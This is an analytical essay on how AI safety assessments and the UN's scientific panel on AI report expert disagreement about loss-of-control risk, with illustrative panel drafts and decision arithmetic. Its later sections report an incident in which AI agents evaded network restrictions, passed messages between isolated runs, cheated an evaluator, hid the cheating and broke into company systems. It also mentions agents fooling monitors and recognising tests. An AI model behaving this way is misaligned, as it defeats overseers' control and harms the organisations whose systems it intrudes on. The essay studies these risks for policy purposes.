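Readers who commented on the institute's summary disputed whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless its members also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument than citing history. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle this. Repeating it with the same people on a different subject would be a good test.

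Even a deep disagreement may be resolvable. Nearly all participants agreed that they should worry more if AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Several concerned participants became less worried when governments paid attention, which is an ordinary response to evidence. The 2023 forecasts are old for this field, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

Scientists could make progress on the ice-sheet dispute more easily because they had a physical model to improve. When DeConto and Pollard added collapsing ice cliffs to their model, other researchers could test it against ancient sea levels and lower the projections. Glaciologists also argued about evidence, such as whether to trust models that extended past trends, but they largely agreed on what ice is made of, how it flows and which measurements would show that a model was wrong.

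No comparable model connects the results of AI tests to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Researchers can measure whether a system evades shutdown in an experiment, but they disagree about how much evasion should raise the estimated chance of extinction, and they have no earlier AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. The systems also change with each generation, so a reassuring result may not apply to the next one. Forecasts can also change what people do. If a warning leads governments to prevent a catastrophe, the sceptics may look right even if the warning was sound.

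## How assessments of AI have handled disagreement

Many disputes about catastrophic risk concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. People who disagree sharply about this have worked on the same assessments. The senior advisers to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report include Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the questions in the 2023 survey on extinction risk, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of that risk.

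### A chair who decides and nominees who can object

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the Safety Report's original rules for settling disputes. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel, mainly government nominees, to a consensus. If meetings don't produce one, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

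The advantage of this arrangement over unanimity is that nobody can hold up the report or force the writers to weaken a finding. But the rules don't require dissenters to give reasons or the summary to mention a dissent.

The rules give this option only to the nominees, not to the writers or senior advisers, so if Dietterich or Hinton had objected to a sentence, they would have had to persuade the chair. Some nominees were also government officials, such as the American nominee for the 2025 edition, who worked at the Department of Commerce. Journalists could easily mistake an official's footnote for a government's objection, which might make the official reluctant to write one.

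As chair, Yoshua Bengio could also give his own view. Writing of the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced test results for its new model, o3. Bengio added a chair's note explaining that the results suggested progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that one of them was a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach. The note was a sensible way to handle late news. It also showed readers whose judgement they were reading, as a footnote from a nominee would.

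The UK government also asked the writers to "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". This duty is separate from recording dissent on the panel, because the writers could report that the field is divided even if all the nominees agreed on how to describe the division.

The 2024 procedure covered only the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025, and the government intended to review it before any further editions. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a process closer to journal peer review. Nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a draft, and the writers and chair adopt their suggestions "where appropriate". The description includes neither a search for consensus nor a right to a footnote. The nominees may still have had that right, but readers of the description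 wouldn't know to look for their objections.

The list of nominating countries also changed. The United States was on it in 2025 but not in 2026, although many of the writers and advisers still work at American universities. The list includes no explanation, so readers can't tell whether the absence has anything to do with the findings. The same is true of the names missing from WHO's report on the origins of COVID-19.

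### Three groups of experts, then two

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published by the UK government, described a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. It grouped expert opinion about the next several years into three views. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe.

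This is much better than a compromise such as "possible but uncertain", because readers can see that the experts disagree widely. But they can't tell how many experts were in each group, or whether "modest" meant 1% or 20%.

The full chapter explains the disagreement in more detail than this summary by separating whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control from whether they would use that ability.

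On the first question, the writers thought AI was unlikely to gain the necessary abilities within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be but belong to different groups because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

On the second question, they presented evidence for both sides:

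- Mathematical models suggest that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually benefit from escaping supervision, since a supervisor might interfere. However, some of the main models assume that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training, which is unrealistic.
- Training with human feedback has made AI systems much less likely to produce offensive text, for example. But more capable systems can also be better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback. In one experiment, people who had too little time to check a system's summaries ended up training it to write convincing but false ones, some with invented quotations.

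A sceptic and a concerned expert could both accept this account, and a reader could learn from it what the two disagree about. The writers suggested that the disagreement arises partly because it is hard to extrapolate from such evidence.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues described two groups instead of three. Some experts believe that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others find them implausible, because they expect either that AI will never become capable enough to cause them or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

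The new wording usefully includes the sceptics' reasons. But it is about a different question, so readers can't use the two editions to judge whether opinion has shifted. The three groups in 2025 disagreed about whether loss of control would happen within several years, while the two groups in 2026 disagree about whether it could ever be catastrophic. The new labels are also vague, since one person might call a 1% chance of extinction plausible and another implausible.

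The middle group from 2025 no longer appears, although the report's own conclusion still reflects its view, calling loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". That is probably a fair description of the field, but it is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it would fit a chance of 1 in 10,000 as well as 1 in 5.

The 2026 chapter adds a third question, whether people will give AI systems the access and permissions they would need to do serious harm. This helps show where people disagree, because a sceptic can accept that a system might be capable and badly motivated but trust its operators to limit its access.

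The change to the executive summary matters more, because many officials will read only that. The 2025 summary described all three groups. The 2026 summary's paragraph on loss of control states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It doesn't mention that experts disagree about the risk, although the next paragraph, on jobs, reports that economists disagree.

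The writers may have wanted the space for new evidence, but the 2025 sentence about the three groups took fewer than 50 words. Leaving it out could mislead some readers into taking the statement about current systems as reassurance, and others into assuming from the mention of improvement that specialists generally expect trouble. The reassurance has also dated quickly, because it relies on research published before December 2025 and AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then.

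Bengio and colleagues handled disagreement about the pace of progress more openly. They presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating improvement, and included forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute. They listed the lack of such estimates for loss of control among the gaps in the evidence.

The contributors also became vaguer about their own differences. In 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including questions about risks. In the 2026 introduction, they wrote only that they "differ on some points".

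### Forty members without a voting rule

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN panel's founding resolution, gives members three-year terms and calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work. It doesn't specify how members should decide what to publish, or what a member who disagrees can do.

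Governments can also decide, at a review in 2027, whether the panel continues. Its members therefore have some reason to avoid offending a large group of countries, even though no government can edit their text.

The resolution asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" but does not require them to report disagreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, nevertheless describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". This is a more demanding task, and readers can fairly judge the report by it.

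The panel's members seem to have adapted their disclaimer about "broad consensus" from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, an earlier, temporary group. That group used almost the same words but claimed a "majority consensus". Both groups describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it wasn't unanimous. The panel's report doesn't specify a threshold stricter than a majority. If a majority is enough, 19 of the 40 members could reject a finding without keeping it out of the report.

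Other members of the UN panel besides its co-chair also had roles in the Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee for the 2025 edition, Hoda Heidari helped to write it, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to both full editions. The overlap is unsurprising, since both bodies wanted prominent researchers, but it makes the two assessments even less independent of each other.

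### What the UN panel wrote about disagreement

The members first met in March 2026 and, according to co-chair Maria Ressa, wrote the report in only about a month and a half. It covers seven broad subjects, from agriculture to child safety, and its treatment of disagreement varies a good deal between them.

| Subject | What the panel reports about disagreement | Does it give a forecast or probability? |
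|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Forecasts differ by about a factor of ten | Yes, several, including a median |
| Interference in elections | Some experts link recent cases to AI, while others dispute this | No |
| Chemical and biological misuse | None, but it lists the extent of the risk as an evidence gap | No |
| Loss of control | None, and it isn't on the list of evidence gaps | No |

The economic section is the most informative. A cautious forecast has AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect the whole economy to be 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey in which the median economist expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in the period to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. ("Productivity" here means output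 for a given amount of labour and capital.)

According to a footnote to this survey, most of the disagreement remains even when the economists all consider the same scenario for AI progress. They disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

At the launch of the report, Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they disagree about how AI will develop in the next few years. If so, the economists should converge as the technology's path becomes clearer, whereas the footnote's explanation implies that they could still disagree about wages even if AI developed exactly as predicted. The footnote deserves more weight because it is based on a survey, although Bengio may have been thinking of other economists. The difference between the two explanations shows why a panel should investigate the cause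 of a disagreement as well as its size.

Elsewhere, the panel more often reports missing evidence than conflicting opinions. The seven gaps it lists include AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and whether governance measures work. Some of these are probably real gaps, because nobody has collected the data, but listing a subject as a gap can also hide a dispute about it.

The report describes loss of control more firmly. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, that existing oversight can't adequately manage it, and that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking. The panel also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report gives no probability for any of this and doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are.

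Members with very different opinions could sign these sentences, because a risk has grown significantly whether it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 or from 10% to 20%. The panel had a better description available in the 2026 Safety Report, which it cites several times and whose loss-of-control chapter describes both groups of experts.

The panel also did not repeat the Safety Report's judgement that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a loss of control. Some members may have thought it out of date by July, or there may have been no room for it. This part of the panel's report leaves out both the sceptics' case and the highest estimates. That doesn't fit the simple version of the argument that consensus mutes alarm, since the agreed text describes a trend that worries people and omits the view that catastrophe is implausible.

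The report's treatment of future progress similarly leaves out most of the uncertainty that Bengio expressed at the launch. The section on possible trajectories describes a short, a medium and a long term, and the last includes self-improving AI agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but doesn't describe a future in which progress stops. At the launch, Bengio stressed that many scenarios were plausible. He saw no evidence that AI had reached a plateau, but said companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the following month. He called himself agnostic about whether AI would soon speed up its own development.

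### A floor or a middle position

Ressa was unusually frank about the effect of seeking agreement. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, she told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. She added that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what remained was "the minimum we all agree on".

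Ressa's account is valuable because she gave it on the day the report came out, while most of the evidence that panels trim their findings comes from outsiders or from members speaking years later. But she was also defending the report, and a co-chair who wants governments to act has a reason to suggest that the members' real views are more worrying than the text.

Her account is also hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. If every member agreed with every finding, the panel didn't need to excuse members from endorsing every point. If some members reject some findings, the report isn't a minimum that they all accept. "The center" and "the floor" are also different positions. On the imaginary panel of five, the middle estimate was 10% and the floor was 1%. A government that believed the report was a floor would add something for the concerns left out, which would be a mistake if the report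 was a middle position.

The panel could settle the matter by publishing its decision rule. It could also state how many members supported its most contested findings. Ressa's description suggests that the panel could identify those findings.

### Criticism and what comes next

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained that the panel hadn't shown how it secures its independence, and the same complaint applies to how it handles disagreement. Without a published procedure, outsiders can't check whether a member with an unpopular view had a fair hearing. The panel's defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, which protects them from outside pressure but not from pressure by colleagues.

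Reporters at the launch were more interested in what the panel had declined to recommend. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. An AFP reporter pointed out that decades of describing climate science had not been enough, and asked whether the panel should at least warn governments what each course of action might lead to.

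Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Governments can discuss policy at a separate UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first took place in Geneva that July.

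This is a good reason not to recommend policies, but it doesn't explain why the panel left out a disagreement about facts. How likely AI is to escape human control is a scientific question, even if nobody can answer it well. The AFP reporter's second suggestion was also compatible with the panel's mandate, because an assessment can describe the likely results of several courses of action without choosing one.

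The panel calls its report preliminary and plans to present its next annual report in New York in May 2027. In the meantime it can issue shorter briefs. Its open-ended list of possible subjects includes child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance measures, but not loss of control. A brief describing the competing views on loss of control could fill the largest gap in the main report.

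### Agreeing on what to study

Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on which research would help. The 2025 Safety Report, which described three groups of experts on loss of control, also found broad consensus on useful research questions, including how fast AI will advance, how AI models work internally, and how developers can make them behave reliably.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities takes this approach throughout. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, wrote it after a conference in Singapore in April 2025. They divided the research needed into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use.

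People don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is to support this research. A sceptic might want better tests to show that the fears are exaggerated, while a concerned researcher might expect the same tests to confirm them. Rival governments and companies can also support much of the research without giving up an advantage.

A consensus on research priorities is of limited use to a government that has to act before the research is finished. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both vote to fund better monitoring, but they would probably disagree about whether to delay the release of a powerful new model until the monitoring works. The list of priorities would not help a minister choose between their positions.

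## How a panel could report disagreement over catastrophic AI risk

The UN panel returned to loss of control sooner than its list of future subjects had suggested. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026, is about an incident at OpenAI. According to the panel's page for the brief, between May and July AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

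This time the panel did mention that experts disagree, which is more than the July report offered. It wrote that some experts think human extinction or marginalisation is plausible, that others dismiss such outcomes as "highly unlikely", and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote the passage in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* and call it a "presumed neutral position". But a minister reading it still can't tell whether the panel's own members would put the odds at 0.1% or 20%.

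### Proposals for AI panels

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a design for the panel while governments were negotiating it. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report by consensus, under a norm of including "all credible positions". A council of 40 countries would then review it. Any one country could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 countries. Separate councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes if all their members agreed.

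This would stop a single delegation from holding up a sentence, as it can at the IPCC. But 27 countries could rewrite a finding over the objections of every expert, and the experts could not record their dissent in footnotes. A scientist who thought the report understated a danger would have to rely on the norm about credible positions, and colleagues who disagreed would help decide whether the scientist's position was credible.

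In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) doubted that any single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive, and recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, and independent scientists outside the UN would write an annual one on the risks of advanced AI. Forecasts and scenarios would go in the scientists' report, because governments could more easily politicise them if they helped with the drafting. That seems the right place for tail risks. But the recommendations are mostly about who should write each report, not how the writers should record their differences. The paper has 24 authors and deals with their differences in a notice that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point".

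Governments followed neither plan. According to Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed one. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the rules. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that, on the day the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking what counted as consensus and what happened to minority positions. They also wanted the panel to present competing views in calibrated language, with the basis for each.

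The vagueness does have one advantage. If the panel wants to report disagreement differently, it doesn't need a government's permission.

### One finding in four drafts

If the ten imaginary experts whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 50% were a panel on AI, they would first have to agree on what they were estimating. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as people being unable to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI that acts on its own. Arguably, OpenAI's agents briefly met this definition last summer, which would make the chance of a loss of control 100%. "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, also needs defining. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it to mean the chance of extinction and others the chance that civilisation collapses.

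The drafts below therefore concern a narrower event, in which AI systems acting outside anyone's control kill more than 10% of humanity before 2050. All four are invented examples.

The panel could look for a sentence that every member accepts:

> *Illustration.* AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and no reliable estimate is available.

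It could publish a majority finding with a signed minority statement:

In this illustration, seven of the ten members put the chance of the catastrophe at 5% or less. The other three have signed a statement: "We put the chance at 10% or more. Agents under test have already broken into other people's systems and tried to hide their cheating. We expect companies to release more capable agents before anyone can reliably detect such behaviour. We would lower our estimate below 5% if outside testers looked for it in two successive generations of models and didn't find it."

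It could print everyone's estimate, with reasons:

A hypothetical panel of ten could report its disagreement this way: "Before discussing the question, members privately gave estimates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The five members at 1% or below think that many separate safeguards would have to fail, and that smaller disasters would make people act first. The three between 2% and 10% agree that people would usually get further chances to act, but doubt that governments would use them. The two at 20% and 50% think one failure could be enough, because a capable system would stop people from correcting it."

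Or it could list the questions that divide the members:

> *Illustration.* Members would change their estimates if they learned the answers to these questions.

| Question | What would raise the low estimates | What would lower the high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents pursue goals that nobody gave them? | Several companies find it in products already on sale | Outside testers stop finding it as models become more capable |
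| Can people tell when agents are hiding something? | Agents often fool monitors that their developers trusted | Monitors catch nearly every attempt that testers plant |
| Do people fix failures in time? | A second breach happens in the same way as an earlier one | Companies close the gap and tell their competitors within weeks |

### What a minister could do with each draft

Imagine a minister who has to decide whether to delay the release of a powerful model until outsiders have tested it. Delay is worthwhile if

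chance of catastrophe × share of the risk that testing removes × cost of catastrophe > cost of delay

Suppose a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad as the delay, and testing would remove a tenth of the risk. The minister should then delay if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.1 × 500), or 2%.

The agreed sentence is useless for this decision because it would be equally true at 0.1% and 50%. The majority finding of "5% or less" isn't much better, because it includes figures on both sides of the 2% threshold. The full list of estimates shows that four members are above the threshold, five are below it and one is exactly on it. The median of 1.5% is an argument against delay, and the mean of 9% is an argument for it. The list leaves the decision open, but it shows the minister that the choice depends on how much weight to give a worried minority.

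The list of questions is more useful once the minister has decided to delay, because the testers can use it to see what to look for and the minister can use it to see which results would justify ending the delay. It doesn't help the minister decide whether to delay.

To use the formula, the minister also needs to know what fraction of the risk compulsory testing would remove, and a panel could ask its members to estimate this too. In the Delphi study that found at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 kinds of AI risk, experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they did this for two futures, one in which organisations carry on as usual and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A panel member who gives 10% without compulsory testing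 and 9% with it thinks the tests would remove a tenth of the risk.

### Extremes, quotation and fringe views

Only the list of estimates shows both extremes. The agreed sentence includes neither. The minority statement includes the member at 50% only under "10% or more", and it leaves the members at 0.1% in a majority whose estimates differ by a factor of 50. The members at 0.1% could write their own statement, but then a panel of ten would have published three texts on one question. The list of questions shows which way members lean but not how far.

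People can quote any of the drafts selectively. A campaigner could take the 50% from the list of estimates, and a company could take the 0.1%. Keeping the numbers together on one short line should make this harder, because a journalist can copy the whole line as easily as part of it. One article provides a little evidence for this. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes in full the 2025 sentence about the three groups of experts on loss of control, so its readers could see that opinion was divided.

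A minority statement is easier to detach from its report, particularly if it is vague. For example, the 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report included a dissent, quoted by Pouget and colleagues, in which Ireland's representative "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Because the note is about tone and not a particular finding, someone could use it to dismiss any page of the report, and the writers have nothing specific to answer.

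The drafts also differ in how they treat fringe views. An agreed sentence excludes them, along with every other unusual opinion. A minority statement can give one person as much space as the rest of the panel, so it needs to pass the same tests of evidence and expertise as the majority view. The list gives each member one number. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99% or more, according to Axios. If someone who agreed with him replaced the member at 50%, readers would see that no other estimate was close.

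The list of questions requires members to say what evidence would change their minds. If a member can't name any, readers have good reason to give that member's estimate little weight, whether it is 99% or 0.1%.

The panel would do best to print the estimates and the questions together, in about a page of a summary. Signed statements would still be useful for a member who thinks the others have misread the evidence, because a full argument doesn't fit in a number or a table.

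### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they consider a guess even when it is expressed as a number.

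A forecaster's good record on other questions is little help in judging their estimate of catastrophic AI risk. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the true chance of some event is 0.01% and a forecaster always says 1%. This error adds an average of about 0.0001 points per question to the penalty, while being ten percentage points out on an ordinary question adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Someone could exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent score. Catching the mistake would take hundreds of settled questions about similar events, because even if the true chance of each event were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 happened.

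However, a forecaster who errs in the other direction, saying 0.01% when the truth is 1%, loses the same 0.0001 points. Such a small penalty is therefore a reason to distrust the low estimates as well as the high ones, and it does not justify a minister treating the risk as zero. In September, according to its press release, the UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

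Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restricting AI development based on these estimates. The exact numbers hardly matter for some policies. If making companies report incidents cost a hundredth as much as the delay and removed the same tenth of the risk, the threshold for supporting it would fall to 0.02%. All ten members would then support it, even if each had overestimated the risk fourfold. If a ban on new models cost 20 times as much as the delay for the same benefit, the threshold would be 40% and only one member would support it.

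Delaying the release is a harder case because its threshold lies in the middle of the estimates. A minister who refuses to look at the numbers still has to decide, and the decision depends on the probability of catastrophe even if nobody states it. Given these costs, releasing the model without a delay makes sense only if that probability is below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Those who fear a catastrophe would put it on the company, because the people a dangerous release might kill haven't agreed to it either. Better forecasting can't settle who should bear the burden.

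Their argument is a good reason to print members' reasoning beside their numbers, so that the people affected can assess it, but a less convincing reason to leave the numbers out. "Highly unlikely" also expresses a controversial belief, and it is harder to check than a number. Ten estimates ranging from 0.1% to 50% would also show a minister how unreliable the estimates are much more vividly than a sentence saying that no reliable estimate exists. The criticism does apply to a panel that prints only an average, because an average hides that unreliability.

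Tucker, Dignum and Ericson would rather argue for action without relying on a contested story about extinction. They blame OpenAI's choices rather than its agents for the break-in, and consider a company's legal liability for misbehaviour enough reason to act. Liability works well for damage that has already happened to an identifiable victim. But the UN panel had already pointed out, in a passage they quote, that it is hard to prove what caused the harm or to decide what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses may be "too large for a single firm to cover". No company could pay for the deaths of 10% of humanity, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the outcome that the ten members disagree about.

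### Who counts as an expert

Nobody is an expert on the whole of this question. A machine-learning researcher may know how training produces unwanted goals but little about how security teams contain a breach, and neither the researcher nor the security team may know how governments behave after a near miss. The UN panel's 40 members have to cover everything from agriculture to child safety, so some of them probably know no more about loss of control than a well-informed minister. A panel could ask members which of the disputed questions they have worked on, then report the answers from those members separately for each question.

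Choosing the members can also determine the result. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the final median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Suppose a sponsor appoints a panel of 11, and everyone gives the median answer of their own side:

| Panel | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six sceptics, five concerned | 0.12% | 9.2% |
| Five sceptics, six concerned | 20% | 11.0% |

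Replacing one person multiplies the median by more than 160 and barely changes the mean. On a panel with two camps, the median mostly reflects which camp has more seats. The full list of estimates would look almost the same for both panels, which is another reason to publish it.

The published objections to the UN panel's membership have mostly been about countries. The United States complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine's representative had reservations about the expert Russia nominated, citing links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC. Only Tucker and colleagues raised the question of what members already believed, pointing out that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Readers couldn't tell, they said, whether the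 emphasis came from the evidence or the membership. To find out, the panel could ask a few hundred outside experts the same questions it answers itself, drawing on people such as those who already take the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, and publish both sets of answers.

Oweke found that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. This could bias their estimates in either direction. A company might want to play down a danger to avoid regulation, but Tucker, Dignum and Ericson suspect AI companies of advertising their models' frightening behaviour because it makes the models sound powerful. Readers therefore can't correct for industry influence by raising every estimate a little.

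Excluding people with ties to AI companies would deprive a panel of information that outsiders don't have. Morse and colleagues proposed keeping AI companies' current employees and well-paid consultants off the committee that writes the main report, but allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data, check it, and remove confidential details before passing it to scientists. The September brief shows why some arrangement is necessary. The panel had to rely largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, although METR had also investigated independently.

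A panel could treat employees of AI companies as witnesses, who give evidence but don't estimate the risk, or it could publish the estimates with and without theirs. If the two members who estimated 0.1% worked for AI companies, leaving them out would raise the median from 1.5% to 3.5%, above the minister's threshold for a delay. If the two members with the highest estimates worked there instead, leaving them out would lower the median to 1%. Readers can make this comparison only if they know each member's interests. The UN General Assembly requires members of the UN panel to disclose their interests throughout their service, but the July report did not include individual declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues note, and the UN panel could do the same.

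### Updating the answer

In its July report, the panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late (United Nations). A slow consensus makes this worse. The IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment, and even with the annual Safety Report, important test results have arrived after the writing was finished.

The September brief came out about two months after the events it describes. The panel managed this speed partly by publishing an "advance unedited" version and promising to post revisions and keep the earlier versions listed. Oweke warns that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Morse and colleagues had suggested a similar compromise. Working groups would report every six months, write extra reports on urgent subjects, and release each report as a preliminary draft once the group had approved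 it.

Estimates are much quicker to revise than prose. Ten people can answer the same question in a day, so a panel could ask it every three months and after any serious incident, keep the wording identical, and print the old answers beside the new ones. If an incident doubled everyone's odds, the lowest estimates would go from 0.1% to 0.2% and the highest from 50% to 67%. The gap would grow even though all the members had learned the same thing, so a wider gap wouldn't by itself be a sign that the discussion was failing.

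Frequent polling could encourage members to overreact to the news. The list of dividing questions offers some protection, because members would have written down beforehand what should change their minds. If a member had listed agents deceiving their monitors as grounds for a higher estimate, but didn't raise their estimate after it happened, the panel could ask why and publish the answer.
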